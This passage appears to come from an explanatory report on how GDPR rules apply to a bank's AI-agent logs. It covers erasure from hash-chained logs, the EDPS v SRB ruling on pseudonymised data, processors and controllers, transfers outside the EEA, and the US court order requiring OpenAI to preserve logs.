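The Board does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. If the designers of a blockchain did not provide for deletion, complying with a request might mean deleting the whole chain. The bank would have even less of an excuse, since it controls its own log and could rebuild it. But rebuilding the log would change every later hash, so the hashes would no longer match those the bank had published to prove its honesty. So the bank has to separate the content before it writes the first entry.

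Whether a pseudonymised log is personal data can depend on who holds it. *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025) concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, replaced the commenters' names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify the people concerned. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which could identify the commenters. The Board's duty to tell people who would receive their data also depended on whether the Board could identify them when it collected the data, not on whether Deloitte could. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

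If the bank sends coded traces to an outside company for anomaly detection, it therefore still has to treat the log as personal data and name the company or its category in the privacy notice. The company might be free of GDPR duties for those traces, but only if it cannot identify anyone from them. This is doubtful when the traces contain free text, since a mention of the only dentist in a village identifies that person without a name. A timestamping authority that receives only the latest hash of the whole log has a much stronger case for being free of those duties. A plain hash of an income is still personal data under the judgment for any recipient who can connect the entry to a customer, because that recipient can also guess the figure.

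### Logs in several companies and countries

Deleting the bank's log does not delete the other records of the run. The AEPD treats an outside service as a processor, acting on the bank's behalf, when it handles personal data as part of the bank's task. The language model's provider and a vendor that supplies the second agent would normally be processors. The credit service and the income sources are more likely to be controllers, with purposes and legal duties of their own.

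The bank can instruct its processors to delete their logs, and its contracts with them should cover this. It cannot order the credit service to do the same. The GDPR does require the bank to inform recipients that it has erased the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and each controller must then decide what its own duties are. The bank needs its log to know whom to inform, so it should send these messages before it deletes the entries.

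A processor may also want to use the logs for its own purposes. The AEPD mentions providers that use data to retrain models or for their own security. This may be lawful, but it is a separate purpose, and the bank must check for such use when choosing the service and again when the terms change.

If a log goes to a country outside the European Economic Area (EEA), the bank needs one of the safeguards the GDPR requires for international transfers and has to record the destination. If there is no safeguard, the AEPD advises redesigning the agent or choosing a different one. It also warns that a software update can start unintended transfers. For example, an update could send traces to a monitoring service outside the EEA even if the agent itself still ran in Europe.

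A court abroad can also override an agreed deletion date. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge handling copyright claims by The New York Times and other publishers, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion or privacy laws required it. As worded, the order also covered European users' chats. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs under the order ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

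The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law, so a US court order does not qualify. OpenAI could rely on the exception for legal claims, but it covers only data necessary for those claims, and necessity is hard to show for every chat of every user. The GDPR also restricts when companies may hand over data in response to a foreign court's demand. A US court order can therefore conflict with a provider's duties under the GDPR, and the provider's European customers cannot resolve that conflict by contract.

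OpenAI said that the order did not affect business API customers with zero-data-retention agreements, since it did not store their content. The AEPD's advice to keep content out of shared components' logs would have had the same benefit. A bank with a zero-data-retention agreement would have had no customer data in the preserved logs, but it would have had to keep its own record of the card-limit run because it could not have got a copy from OpenAI.
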